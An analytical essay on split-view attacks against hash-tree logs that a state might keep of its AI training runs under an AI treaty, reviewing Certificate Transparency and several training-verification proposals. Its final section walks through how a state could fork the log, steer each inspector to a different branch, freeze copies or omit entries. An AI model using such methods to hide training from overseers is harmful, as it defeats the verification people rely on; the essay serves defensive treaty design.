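# Split-view attacks on append-only logs of AI training runs

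## Append-only logs built from hash trees

In a split-view attack, the party that keeps a tamper-evident log shows different readers different histories, each of which passes that reader's own checks. Under an AI agreement, a state might keep such a log of its AI training runs (a training log). It would add an entry for each run and could not remove or alter an old entry without leaving evidence.

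Suppose the state has logged four runs. An inspector from one treaty partner asks for the current record and receives a short signed statement containing the number of entries, four, and a 64-digit fingerprint of their contents. The third entry stands for a very large run. On the same day, an inspector from another partner makes the same request and receives a statement with the same number of entries, signed with the same key. Its fingerprint is different because the third entry in this copy stands for a small run. Both signatures are valid, and the state can prove to either inspector that a listed entry belongs to the record that inspector was shown. Neither inspector has evidence of a discrepancy until they compare the two statements.

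Engineers have studied this problem mostly in the logs that record website certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162) notes that the same mechanism could log any binary data, but describes it only for certificates. Applying it to treaties is therefore an inference, and some assumptions that hold for the web do not hold for treaties.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

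A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, and the same data always produces the same string. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) explains that such a function is useful because nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same output. A hash function can lose this property. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but in 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical way to create two messages with the same SHA-1 hash. Cox recommends SHA-256, which has a 256-bit output, and expects it to fail eventually too. This matters for a record meant to last as long as a treaty, because an existing log cannot switch hash functions. Under the rules of Laurie and colleagues, the operator has to freeze the old log and start a new one.

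A state can commit to the contents of a file by publishing its hash. If the state hands over the hash today and the file next year, the inspector can hash the file and compare the result with the earlier hash. A substituted file would not match. The hash alone keeps the contents secret only if nobody can guess them, because anyone with the hash can check a guess by hashing it. A careful state would therefore hash the file together with a long random number and reveal both later.

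To make digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, and nobody without the private key can forge a valid signature. The two inspectors in the example can therefore use the statements they received as evidence. The state cannot disown either statement, except, as Cox notes, by claiming that someone had compromised its systems entirely.

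### A tree of four entries

The state could hash all four entries in one go, and that would commit it to them. But an inspector who wanted to check one entry would then need all of them, which becomes absurd at a million entries. Ralph Merkle's doctoral thesis of 1979 introduced the structure that avoids this, now known as a Merkle tree. Call the entries d0 to d3, write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. In the version that Laurie and colleagues specify, the tree grows from the bottom:

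```
h0 = H(00 ‖ d0)    h1 = H(00 ‖ d1)    h2 = H(00 ‖ d2)    h3 = H(00 ‖ d3)

h01 = H(01 ‖ h0 ‖ h1)                 h23 = H(01 ‖ h2 ‖ h3)

root R = H(01 ‖ h01 ‖ h23)
```

The prefixes 00 and 01 distinguish entries from inner nodes. Without them, a dishonest operator could present the strings h0 ‖ h1 and h2 ‖ h3 as two entries, and this two-entry log would have the same root as the original log of four.

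Changing one character of d2 changes h2, which changes h23, which changes R. The diagram in Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* shows the same cascade for four records. In the opening example, the second inspector's copy has a different entry, d2′, in third place, so that inspector's statement contains a different root, R′.

A log's length is usually not a power of two, so the rule for n entries is to split the list at the largest power of two smaller than n, build a tree for each part in the same way, and hash their roots together. The tree's shape depends only on n, so the size and the root together fix the entire list, including its order.

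The operator shows that d2 is in the log with root R by supplying an inclusion proof, here the two hashes h3 and h01. The inspector hashes d2 to get h2, combines h2 with h3 to get h23, combines h01 with h23, and checks that the result equals R. To pass off d2′ as part of the same tree, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along that path, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

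The proof stays short because each level of the tree adds only one hash: the inspector has already computed one member of the pair and needs only its sibling. Each level up halves the number of nodes, so a tree of n entries has about log2(n) levels, which is two for 4 entries, four for 16, and twenty for a million. With SHA-256, twenty hashes take up 640 bytes. The count is approximate because uneven trees have some shorter branches. In a seven-entry example from Laurie and colleagues, the first entry needs three hashes and the last needs two.

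The signed statement that each inspector received is a tree head. It contains a timestamp, the number of entries and the root hash, and the operator signs these together. Certificate Transparency calls it a "signed tree head", or STH; some newer designs call it a "checkpoint". *Modern Transparency Logs* (Valsorda) gives a sample a few lines long, containing the log's name, its size (109482), the root and the signatures. An inspector who keeps just those lines can check any entry the operator later produces, however long the log. But an inclusion proof contains no information about the roots that other people hold. The proof for d2 against R and the proof for d2′ against R′ are both valid.

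### Why the web adopted such logs

Websites identify themselves to browsers with certificates, in which a certification authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain. Browsers came to trust several hundred of these authorities, and any of them could vouch for any domain. On 28 August 2011 someone used a false certificate from one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* reports that DigiNotar had known of the breach for more than a month, and that later analysis found at least 531 fraudulent certificates. The full number may never be known, because DigiNotar lacked complete records of the certificates its systems had wrongly issued. The company was bankrupt within a month of the attack.

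A public list of every certificate would at least have made the false ones visible, and a suitable data structure already existed. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes how an untrusted log operator can use a hash tree to answer auditors' challenges. With a few hashes, the operator can prove that an entry is in the log (an inclusion proof) or that today's log extends yesterday's (a consistency proof). Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper designed Certificate Transparency around this idea in 2012.

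The system has three main roles besides the authorities themselves:

- The log accepts certificates, returns a signed promise to add each one within a fixed delay, and publishes tree heads.
- Monitors download every new entry, check that the entries produce the published root, and look for certificates that a domain's owner never asked for.
- The client, usually a browser, refuses certificates that lack the logs' promises.

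An authority can still issue a false certificate under this arrangement, but it must put the certificate where the victim can find it, and someone has to look there to discover it.

Certificate logging was already in use when it had an early success in September 2015. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found an entry in the logs for a google.com certificate it had never requested, which Symantec's Thawte brand had issued during an internal test. Symantec then disclosed 23 such test certificates. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google found more within minutes using only the logs, and a second Symantec audit then found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Symantec's first audit had missed most of these certificates, and the public logs allowed outsiders to show that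 it was incomplete. Google responded by demanding that Symantec log all its certificates from June 2016. Chrome had previously required logging only for "extended validation" certificates.

The logs remain in daily use. In October 2026, Chrome's security team used them to find and block unauthorised certificates after attacks on the national domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, according to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026). CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* puts the number of certificates at 32. The software around the trees is changing. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's Encrypt, a large free certificate authority, would shut down its logs of the original type in February 2026 and write only to a newer type. Ristić (2026),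 in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects Merkle Tree Certificates, which merge certificates with the log itself, to be in production by roughly the end of 2027.

On the web, the organisation that issues a certificate need not control the logs that record it, and browsers ask for promises from at least two logs. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains that hiding a false certificate under these rules would require a dishonest authority to collude with two dishonest logs. A training log would lack this separation, because a state that both trains the models and keeps the log could deceive others without outside help.

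### Append-only and globally consistent

These logs involve two guarantees that are often described as one, and an operator can honour either while breaking the other. A log is append-only for a reader if what that reader sees now extends what they saw before. It is globally consistent if different readers see the same thing. Crosby and Wallach are asking for the append-only property when they require that the log "as seen now" agree with how it was seen in the past.

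The first of the two inspectors holds R, for the list d0, d1, d2, d3, and the second holds R′, for d0, d1, d2′, d3. A month later the state adds a fifth entry, d4, to both copies. Each inspector asks for a consistency proof from four entries to five and gets a valid one, because the new tree extends the old tree that inspector saw. The state has shown each inspector a consistent append-only log, and it can go on doing so for years.

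More diligence by either inspector alone would not help. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, define three separate kinds of security for a log:

| Property | What the operator must be unable to do |
|---|---|
| Membership | Give a valid inclusion proof for an entry that is not in the log |
| Append-only | Give a valid consistency proof between two tree heads when neither list of entries begins with the whole of the other |
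| Split-view resistance | Present different views of the log to different readers |

Hash trees let a reader verify that an entry is in the log and that the log has only been appended to. They cannot ensure that all readers see the same log if each reader communicates only with the operator, because the operator can keep a separate, valid append-only log for each reader.

In the opposite failure, a state could show all inspectors the same history and later replace d2 with d2′ for all of them. Comparing their newest tree heads would not reveal the change, because the heads would all match. Anyone who had kept a tree head from before the switch would detect it, since no valid consistency proof leads from the old root to the new one. An inspector who arrived after the switch would have no earlier tree head to check against.

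The append-only property makes a split view harder to keep up. Cox points out that an operator who has lied to one reader must keep that reader on the alternate history forever, and that a single slip about who gets which version exposes the lie. Cox concludes that detection is easy, but this depends on two readers comparing what they have received, which somebody has to arrange.

A recent incident shows how much people rely on global consistency, often without mentioning it. In October 2026 it emerged that eight signing certificates of the authority eMudhra had badly generated keys, which anyone could have worked out from the certificates since April 2025. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a web page about the case, argues that browsers that require logging could not have been attacked, because the logs have no entries under those certificates from that period. This argument from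 absence holds only if researchers searched the same logs that everyone else would have seen. That assumption is reasonable when there are several independent log operators. An inspector who concluded from a training log that a state had carried out no forbidden run would be making the same argument from a single log kept by the state under suspicion.

The designers of Certificate Transparency changed their view of how far a hash tree removes the need to trust a log, or at least how they described it. Laurie wrote in 2014 that the system introduces no trusted third party, but added that everyone who uses a log should check with the others that they have all seen the same one. An earlier draft of RFC 9162, with Laurie as first author, still stated that Merkle trees avoid the need to "blindly trust" logs, because readers can compare roots. In the final text, Laurie and colleagues concede that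 a log can get around their auditing by showing inconsistent views to different clients. "Therefore," they write, "it is necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party", and they leave the remedies outside the document. They list the append-only property and the consistency of the view across all readers as separate things to audit, but a later passage conflates the two by describing the comparison of tree heads between clients as a way to detect violations of the append-only property.

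Browser makers can accept having to trust logs because they choose the operators (Chrome accepted six in 2023, according to Educated Guesswork) and can drop one that misbehaves. Treaty partners can't choose or drop the operator of a training log, because it is the state under inspection. If they read the log separately and never compare tree heads, they have to trust that state's account of what it trained.

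## What a training log would record and who would read it

No AI agreement in force requires a training log, so the best guide to its contents is research proposals for verifying such agreements. They describe records of model weights, entire workloads, network traffic and single training steps. In some proposals the state's own computers make the record, and in others a device installed by the inspecting party does. This difference matters for split views because a state can show two histories only if it controls what each reader receives.

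### Snapshots and registers of workloads

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, over many thousands of steps. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally hash the weights in their memory and store the hash on the chip. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips. The developer would have to account for each hash with training records, which the inspectors could check by re-running short segments of the training. The log would be spread across thousands of chips, and a single "Verifier" would collect it by going to the machines. Later proposals have mostly kept this arrangement of one Verifier and one "Prover", the party under inspection.

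*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chips record whole workloads. Each chip would sign certificates stating, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and data. It would also keep a count of these certificates that can only increase, so that the Verifier could detect whether the state had deleted any. The Verifier would include a fresh random number in each request for the count, so that the state could not replay an old answer.

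Unlike a tree head, this counter gives a size but no root. However, because the chips sign the certificates, the state can withhold one but cannot write a second version of it. To show two inspectors different histories, it would first have to break the chips' security. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips would withstand attacks by a state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such security features from Intel and AMD.

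They therefore also consider network taps, separate devices that copy the data passing between servers. The taps would log random samples of the data itself, for analysis on computers that both sides had secured. They would log only samples because keeping everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which each data centre would keep a registry of what its chips had done. The other side would check parts of the registry, for instance by re-running some declared workloads in a data centre that both sides trust. This is meant to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its registry accounts for 7.1 million of them, and the checks confirm the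 entries, at most 100,000 remain for undeclared work.

The idea does not depend on hashing, though a state could put such a registry into a hash tree. A split view would then be limited by the need to account for computing time. If the state left a large training run out of one partner's copy, that copy would show many idle hours. The state would have to replace the run with a harmless workload of the same size and be ready to defend that entry if the partner checked it. Scher and Thiergart do not discuss this case. They suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China would verify each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement, in which each registry has one foreign reader.

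### Hashes taken from network traffic

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose that a device make the record instead of the state. Every cable between a data centre and the outside world would run through this device, which would hash the traffic. Only the hashes would go to the verifier, over a dedicated optical fibre. A passive splitter on that fibre, essentially two strands of glass fused together, would give the prover an identical copy. The prover could then confirm that only correct hashes leave over the fibre, and both sides could time each hash as it arrives. The prover would keep the underlying data and have to produce it if the verifier later challenged a hash.

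The device can hash every network packet separately, produce a single hash a month, or do anything in between, but checking a monthly hash means recomputing a month of work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a centre with 100,000 chips that sends out 200 million tokens (word fragments) per second, each in its own packet with its own hash. Each year, the verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes and the prover 1,260 petabytes of data, and the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million. They call this a pessimistic upper bound. Hashing packets in groups of a hundred would cut the verifier's share to two petabytes.

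These figures are for a centre that answers customers' requests. The device would catch the results of a secret training run if they left through a tapped cable, but it does not monitor the data that chips exchange inside the building during training. Cankaya and colleagues leave tapping that internal traffic to later work.

A state could not rewrite the record for this verifier, who already has it. But a third country without its own fibre would have to get the hashes from the state or the verifier, and either could alter them. The paper has one prover and one verifier, so it does not cover this case.

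Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft, places such taps in a larger system. Both sides store the same hashes, and the prover, a state, adds a manifest that explains them. A public version might list one range of hashes as a reply to a customer and the next as a file download. The state could in principle give two readers different explanations of the same hashes, although each explanation would have to pass spot checks against the data.

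The draft leaves open where the verifier is. The fibre carrying the hashes has to cross territory the prover controls, and the prover might drop some hashes on the way. Cankaya suggests placing a proxy for the verifier in or near the facility, and having the taps sign the roots of Merkle mountain ranges. A Merkle mountain range is a form of hash tree suited to a device that only appends. It keeps a row of complete trees and merges any two of equal size, so seven entries form trees of four, two and one, and adding an eighth merges them all into one tree of eight. If a hash went missing, the rest would no longer produce the signed root.

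Such a root would in effect be a tree head signed by a measuring device instead of by the inspected state. Cankaya raises it as protection against lost messages, but it could also help against split views if several inspecting parties trusted the tap's key and compared the roots they received. The draft's threat model has only two sides, each made up of a government and its companies. But one of its example rules would have developers commit their model checkpoints to "at least one independent governing body", which would allow more readers.

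### A log of every training step

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) gives the most detailed design for a training log. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In this design, the proofs show that a training run followed a procedure set in advance, and the log provides fixed reference points for those proofs.

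Before training, the developer publishes one hash:

```
h_commit = H( H(arch_spec) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(w0) )
```

`arch_spec` stands for a machine-readable description of one complete training step, including the model's layers, the numerical precision and the seed that determines the order of the data. `w0` stands for the initial weights. An agreement could add a fourth part, the hash of a public list of declared limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Each later proof would include a running total of operations and would fail once the total passed the limit.

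A published hash shows only what the developer intends. The auditor therefore picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer must run one training step on them and prove it did so correctly. The rest of the record starts from the resulting weights.

During the run, the chips compute Merkle roots of six arrays of intermediate results in every layer at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 126 layers, that makes 756 roots per step, covering about 35 gigabytes of data. The developer supplies all of these roots and could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place, so the auditor also installs taps between the servers to hash the messages passing between them. For clusters that don't yet have taps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow a weaker version that uses network cards with signed software.

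A hash chain ties the steps together:

```
anchor_0 = H( "ANCHOR/INIT" ‖ h_commit )
anchor_t = H( "ANCHOR/LINK" ‖ anchor_(t−1) ‖ Com(w_t) ‖ h_t ‖ t )
```

`Com(w_t)` is the root over everything the developer committed to at step t, and `h_t` is the tap's tag for that step's traffic. Each link includes the previous one, so a change at step 500 alters every later anchor. A chain requires longer proofs than a hash tree. In a run of 100,000 steps, showing that the final anchor includes step 500 takes the commitments of all 99,500 later steps, while a tree would need about 17 hashes. This hardly matters for a single run, because the commitments and tags for the whole run total 6.4 megabytes at 32 bytes per value, and the layer roots add about 2.4 gigabytes.

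Before training, the auditor chooses a secret seed and publishes a commitment to it. After the last step, T, the auditor signs `h_commit`, T and `anchor_T` together. This is the terminal anchor, which fixes the order of events. The auditor reveals the seed only after signing, and the seed determines which steps the developer must prove. A developer who knew the seed earlier could cheat on the steps that nobody would check.

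Here the reader signs instead of the log operator, and the formal definition provides for only one verifier key. Two auditors with separate keys could each sign a different chain for the same run. In the basic design, the reader signs only once, at the end, so nobody has a signed statement to compare during the weeks or months of training.

A "public ledger" is supposed to ensure that all readers see the same history. The overview diagram shows the developer committing its roots to one, and the security analysis treats the resulting transcript as a single public object. The bound on undetected cheating has terms for broken commitments, unlucky sampling, false proofs, a leaked seed and a forged signature, but no term for a ledger that shows different readers different contents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues come closest to the issue when they discuss a variant for developers who delete old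 data as they go. They note that a full theorem for it would need an explicit "timing/bulletin-board model". In cryptography, a bulletin board is an idealised public board whose contents look the same to everyone. They also list as an open problem how to keep commitments consistent when a run spans several data centres, but that concerns multiple measuring points rather than multiple readers.

A chain covers one run and contains no information about runs that the developer never declared. A national training log would presumably sit above the chains and record each run's `h_commit`, and later its terminal anchor, in an entry for that run. Each of the four entries in the opening example could be such a pair.

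For a run with a budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2–10%, or $2–10 million. Most of it comes from making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable. They measured that part at 1.6–8.2% on a model with seven billion weights running on eight chips, then extrapolated to a model almost sixty times as large. Hashing would add 0.5–1.5% if someone writes an optimised program for it, and a mixed programme of audits would add about $326,000. They think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. The greatest risk in their plan was that nobody had yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the step that works out how to change each weight, for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use.

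Keeping a chained record of training is feasible at smaller scale. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a signed, append-only chain with a record for every update. Each record commits to the data used and to fingerprints of the model before and after the update. (Their "witness" is the record itself, not a party that cosigns tree heads.) With this recording, training a model with two billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The aim is to make research papers trustworthy, and anyone may check the published record. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge the output of a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine, which is a strong assumption when the trainer is a state.

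Other recent systems commit less often. Under *SciCheck* (2026), a researcher records one Merkle root on a blockchain for each epoch, a full pass through the training data. Under *OVIG* (2026), the trainer posts two roots after training ends, one for the final model and one for the series of checkpoints. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies commitments to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, and splits the data into chunks that the chips hash in parallel so that hashing does not delay training. Infrequent commitments would be a weakness in a treaty, because a state that publishes nothing until the run is over has the whole run to prepare a second history.

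### Why the entries are commitments

A developer's weights, data and methods are among its most valuable secrets, and a rival state would be reading the log. Size is also an obstacle, since one copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, while a hash takes up 32 bytes. All the designs built on hashes therefore leave the data with the developer, who later opens selected entries inside a guarded facility or through a zero-knowledge proof.

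Logging hashes instead of plain descriptions makes a split view harder to notice by chance. Two inspectors who had read plain descriptions of the same run might notice in conversation that their accounts differed, but they wouldn't notice a difference between two random-looking hashes unless they set out to compare them. They can, however, compare hashes without passing any of the state's secrets to each other.

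Hashing would not keep easily guessed entries secret. Cankaya and colleagues consider a device that hashes each outgoing token separately. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every possible message in advance and look up the hashes it receives. With one specialised chip computing 200 trillion hashes a second for a month, the verifier could recover any sequence of up to about four tokens, or about seven if it had to check only the thousand most likely continuations at each point. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

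Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues address the same danger by having the tap mix a secret key into its hashes and hiding the key from the verifier. As a result, the verifier cannot recompute the tags on its own. Their `arch_spec` might also be guessable, since many models share a standard layout, unless the random seeds it contains are long and secret.

Even hashes that perfectly hide their contents reveal information through their number and order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say their public transcript reveals the length of the run, the training schedule and other declared settings, the size of the proofs, and the steps chosen for audit. The structure of the record also shows how many layers the model has. They consider this acceptable because a regulator would already know it, but a rival government might not know it.

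The timing of entries would reveal more. A gap in a chain of training steps suggests a breakdown or a restart, and the rate of hashes from a centre serving customers follows demand through the day. Cankaya and colleagues pass the hashes through a stage that evens out their timing, mainly to stop the device from secretly signalling to the verifier.

A state could cite these leaks as a reason to show some partners less than others, which would give it cover for a split view. A hash tree lets the state give every partner the same tree head and open different entries to each, so it does not need different logs to limit what each partner sees.

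### Who would read the log

The proposals differ as much in their readers as in their contents:

| Proposal | When it records | Reader | Where the reader gets the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Occasional snapshots | One verifier | Memory on the chips |
| Baker and colleagues (certificates) | Each workload | One verifier | Certificates signed by the chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Each workload | The other state | The data centre's registry |
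| Cankaya and colleagues | Each group of packets | One verifier | A fibre from the tap |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Each training step | One auditor, who signs; the public | A "public ledger" |
| Liu and Sharma | Each update | Anyone | The published record |
| *SciCheck* | Each epoch | A checking scientist | A blockchain ledger |
| *OVIG* | Once, after training | A committee | A blockchain |

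If a design has only one verifier, it doesn't need a way to check that different readers see the same log. Designs with a public record or ledger assume that everyone sees the same one. An actual agreement would have to name the log's readers, and past arms control agreements offer some guidance.

Many arms control agreements name no inspector. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University reviewed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and reports that 40% of the regulated weapons had no oversight. In *Who Watches?*, a short study from a research sprint at the Centre, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 31 agreements that provided for verification and counted 99 mechanisms. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, the parties did the inspecting under 53% of mechanisms, a body set up by the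 treaty under 26%, and an existing outside body under 21%.

Institutions ran only 21% of all mechanisms, but they were responsible for 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, in which one party accuses another. These numbers are small, and they describe what treaties provide for more than what inspectors have done. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that no state has ever invoked the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge procedure.

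The threat from a split view depends on which of these models an agreement follows. If two states inspect only each other, each log has one foreign reader, so the state keeping the log has no other partner to show a different history. A split view becomes possible if that state signs similar agreements with several countries and each reads the log separately, or if one country's successive inspection teams fail to pass on the tree heads they received. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments while preparing an international inspectorate, so logs may well have separate readers before they have a shared one.

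A multilateral agreement whose parties do their own inspecting is the most exposed to split-view attacks, because it has several readers from the start and none of them is responsible for knowing what the others have seen. Having a treaty body read the log for everyone removes most of the opportunity, but its members then depend on that body's copy. If a member also checks the log for itself, it becomes a second reader, and the state could show it a different version.

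## How a state could show different histories to different inspectors

To show two inspectors different histories, a state has to sign two incompatible records, send each to the right inspector, and keep the inspectors from comparing them for as long as the agreement lasts.

### A state that has to stay undetected

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya assumes as the worst case that a government and all its domestic companies act together. For a training log, the state would then hold the signing key, decide what its developers report, and run the networks that inspectors use on its territory. A developer that found its own run misdescribed in the log would keep quiet. Scher and Thiergart assume that such a state might spend billions of dollars to evade verification, so the cost of running a second log would not deter it.

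In this model, the state cannot find two inputs with the same hash, forge another party's signature, or take back a tree head that an inspector has already carried home. The inspectors are also honest, since a state that had bribed an inspector would not need to deceive that inspector.

*Attack and Threat Model for Certificate Transparency* (Kent, 2018) names criminals and nation states as the main adversaries for the web. Either might take over a log and hide entries from all readers or only from chosen ones. Kent adds that any use outside the web would need its own attack model, though most elements would probably carry over. Nobody appears to have published one for training logs, so applying Kent's cases to a treaty is an inference.

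The state's main constraint is that it wants to stay in the agreement while breaking it. Cankaya borrows a model of such "covert" adversaries from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating does not pay if

```
probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain
```

Suppose a state wants to hide one large run by showing inspectors two different histories, and it would lose twenty times what the run is worth if caught. Cheating is worthwhile only while the chance of detection stays below 5%. If there is a 1% chance each quarter that two inspectors will compare their records, the risk in any single quarter looks acceptable, but the cumulative risk passes 5% in the sixth quarter and reaches 18% after five years. The state cannot avoid this by ending the deception after the fifth quarter, because it has no way to rejoin the two histories.

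Cankaya also points out that a state can test its attacks in secret on a replica of the verification system. It could run the inspectors' checking software on both histories before showing either to an inspector. But it could not learn from these tests whether two inspectors will later talk to each other.

### From one history to two

The state starts with an honest log. In the example of four runs, both inspectors' copies begin with d0 and d1, so a tree head signed at size two fits both. Starting honestly helps the state because inspectors may well compare tree heads in the first months, when the agreement is new and everyone is paying attention.

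The fork point is the first entry at which the copies differ, here d2 in one and d2′ in the other. R and R′ are different tree heads for a log of four entries, so they cannot both belong to one append-only history. When the state signs both, cryptographers call it equivocation. Treitz's *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) calls a split-view attack a partition attack, and *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, by Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, calls it a split-world attack.

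An operator can make two inspectors' copies of the log differ by altering, omitting, adding or reordering entries. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) examines logs of software updates, where the victim's tree might contain an extra entry for a backdoored update or lack the entry for an update the attacker wants to hide. For a training log, replacing an entry looks safer for the operator than omitting it, because an omission makes one copy shorter and the inspectors might reveal the difference by mentioning the number of entries in passing.

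From the fork point on, the state maintains two branches. This takes very little computing. In a log of about a million entries, replacing one entry changes only its own hash and the twenty above it, up to the root. At any given size, the inclusion proofs for an unaltered entry differ between the branches in exactly one hash. To show that d0 is in the log, for example, the state gives one inspector h1 and h23 and the other h1 and h23′.

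Keeping the false branch plausible takes more work. If the state deploys or further trains a model produced by the hidden run, it has to invent another origin for the model in the false branch and keep later entries there consistent with that origin.

Each inspector's own checks succeed on either branch, even if the inspector downloads every entry, as monitors do on the web.

### Sending each reader to the right branch

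The state has to recognise which reader is asking so that it can answer from the right branch. In the interface that Chuat and colleagues describe, a reader requests a consistency proof by giving two tree sizes. If both branches have the same sizes, the state can't tell from the request which branch the reader has been shown. A proof from the wrong branch would fail against the tree head the reader holds, and even one such failure could expose the attack.

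Fasllija notes in *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems* that a server can tailor its answers to clients that identify themselves but not to anonymous ones, so a client can request the same tree head both ways and compare the answers. Treaty inspectors would rarely be able to ask anonymously, because there are few of them, the state knows their names, and they would probably read the log through an official account or in a room the state provides. If each inspecting party had its own terminal or cable inside the facility, the state would only need to connect each one to the branch meant for that party.

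Keeping the branches apart is the hardest part, and controlling the network helps less than it does on the web. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, warn that an internet provider under an authoritarian state can block a victim's access to honest logs, and that the victim may never notice without moving to another network. Chuat and colleagues consider a whole country behind a firewall. They expect such an attack to be detected as soon as one user takes a device abroad and connects to a server that compares tree heads, provided enough clients and servers take part.

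Inspectors go home after every visit, so a state could not rely on a firewall for long and would need rules to stop them from comparing what they saw. It might insist that tree heads stay in the reading room, or negotiate a confidentiality clause that forbids each party to pass on anything from the log. Such a clause would look reasonable, because a real log does contain sensitive information. Kent notes that comparing logs can fail if a reader has no trustworthy partner to compare with, and the clause could leave an inspecting party in that position even though its inspectors can travel freely.

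The state might also try to find out which parties share tree heads. Some signature schemes allow many valid signatures on the same text, and Laurie and colleagues warn that an operator could use them to trace clients. A state could give each inspecting party a differently signed copy of the same tree head, then identify who had passed on any copy that turned up elsewhere. If the state did this before the fork, it could learn without risk whether the parties compare tree heads. Laurie and colleagues recommend either using signature schemes that always produce the same signature for the same text or issuing only one signed tree head for each tree size.

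### Related attacks

A state can freeze one inspector's copy of the log while the others keep growing. Hof and Carle describe the same attack on software updates, where the victim keeps receiving an old version with known flaws. The frozen copy matches the beginning of the full log, so a valid consistency proof connects it to the longer version. The state can therefore let the inspector catch up later without leaving a contradiction.

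A short freeze may not break the rules. Certificate logs have a maximum merge delay, the deadline for adding an entry after the operator promises to include it. Laurie and colleagues allow an operator to serve a tree head as old as that delay, so a false certificate can be in use for up to twice the delay before anyone can audit it. Treitz gives 24 hours as the typical maximum delay, which would allow up to two days of use. If a treaty copied the rule but allowed three months to add each entry, a run could stay hidden for six months.

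To maintain a longer freeze, the state must put a new date on an old tree. Suppose one inspector holds a tree head for 40 entries dated 1 March, and another receives one for 30 entries dated 8 March. An append-only log cannot shrink, so the two signed tree heads contradict each other as clearly as two different roots would. Chuat and colleagues include this comparison of dates and sizes among their checks.

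Treitz calls it an omission attack when the operator signs a promise to include an entry but never adds it. Every reader may see the same log, so comparing tree heads would not reveal the omission. The evidence is the signed promise and the operator's failure to produce an inclusion proof, and only someone who has the promise knows what to look for. In a training log, the promise would normally go to the developer, who in this model is on the state's side. The omission would be risky for the state only if an inspector who had seen the run also received the promise.

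A state could also start a second log under the same key, with no shared beginning. This would work against an inspector who joined the agreement late and had no earlier tree head, because the state could invent the whole history without having to match entries the inspector had already seen. Requiring the state to run two official logs in parallel would not prevent this. Hof and Carle note that when one group operates two software logs, anyone who compromises one has probably compromised the other.

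Somebody who steals the signing key can also show different histories to different inspectors, without the state's knowledge. Syta and colleagues call this "equivocating in secret". Kent writes that the thief of a log key can sign promises to include entries that never reach the real log, or can also run an "evil twin" that answers requests from the targeted readers. To run the evil twin, the thief has to intercept those readers' connections to the real log.

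Kent notes that an auditor who found the discrepancy might blame the honest operator, whose log might then have to shut down. In a treaty, this gives an outsider a motive for the attack that the state itself lacks. A rival that wanted the agreement to collapse could forge a second history and make sure somebody found it.

### Why not tell everyone the same lie?

A state that controls its log can write a false entry and show it to everyone. If nobody can check the entry, this works better for the state than a split view, because it creates no contradictory signatures and inspectors who compare tree heads find no inconsistency. Defences against split views don't catch such an entry, so a training log also needs a way to test whether its entries are true.

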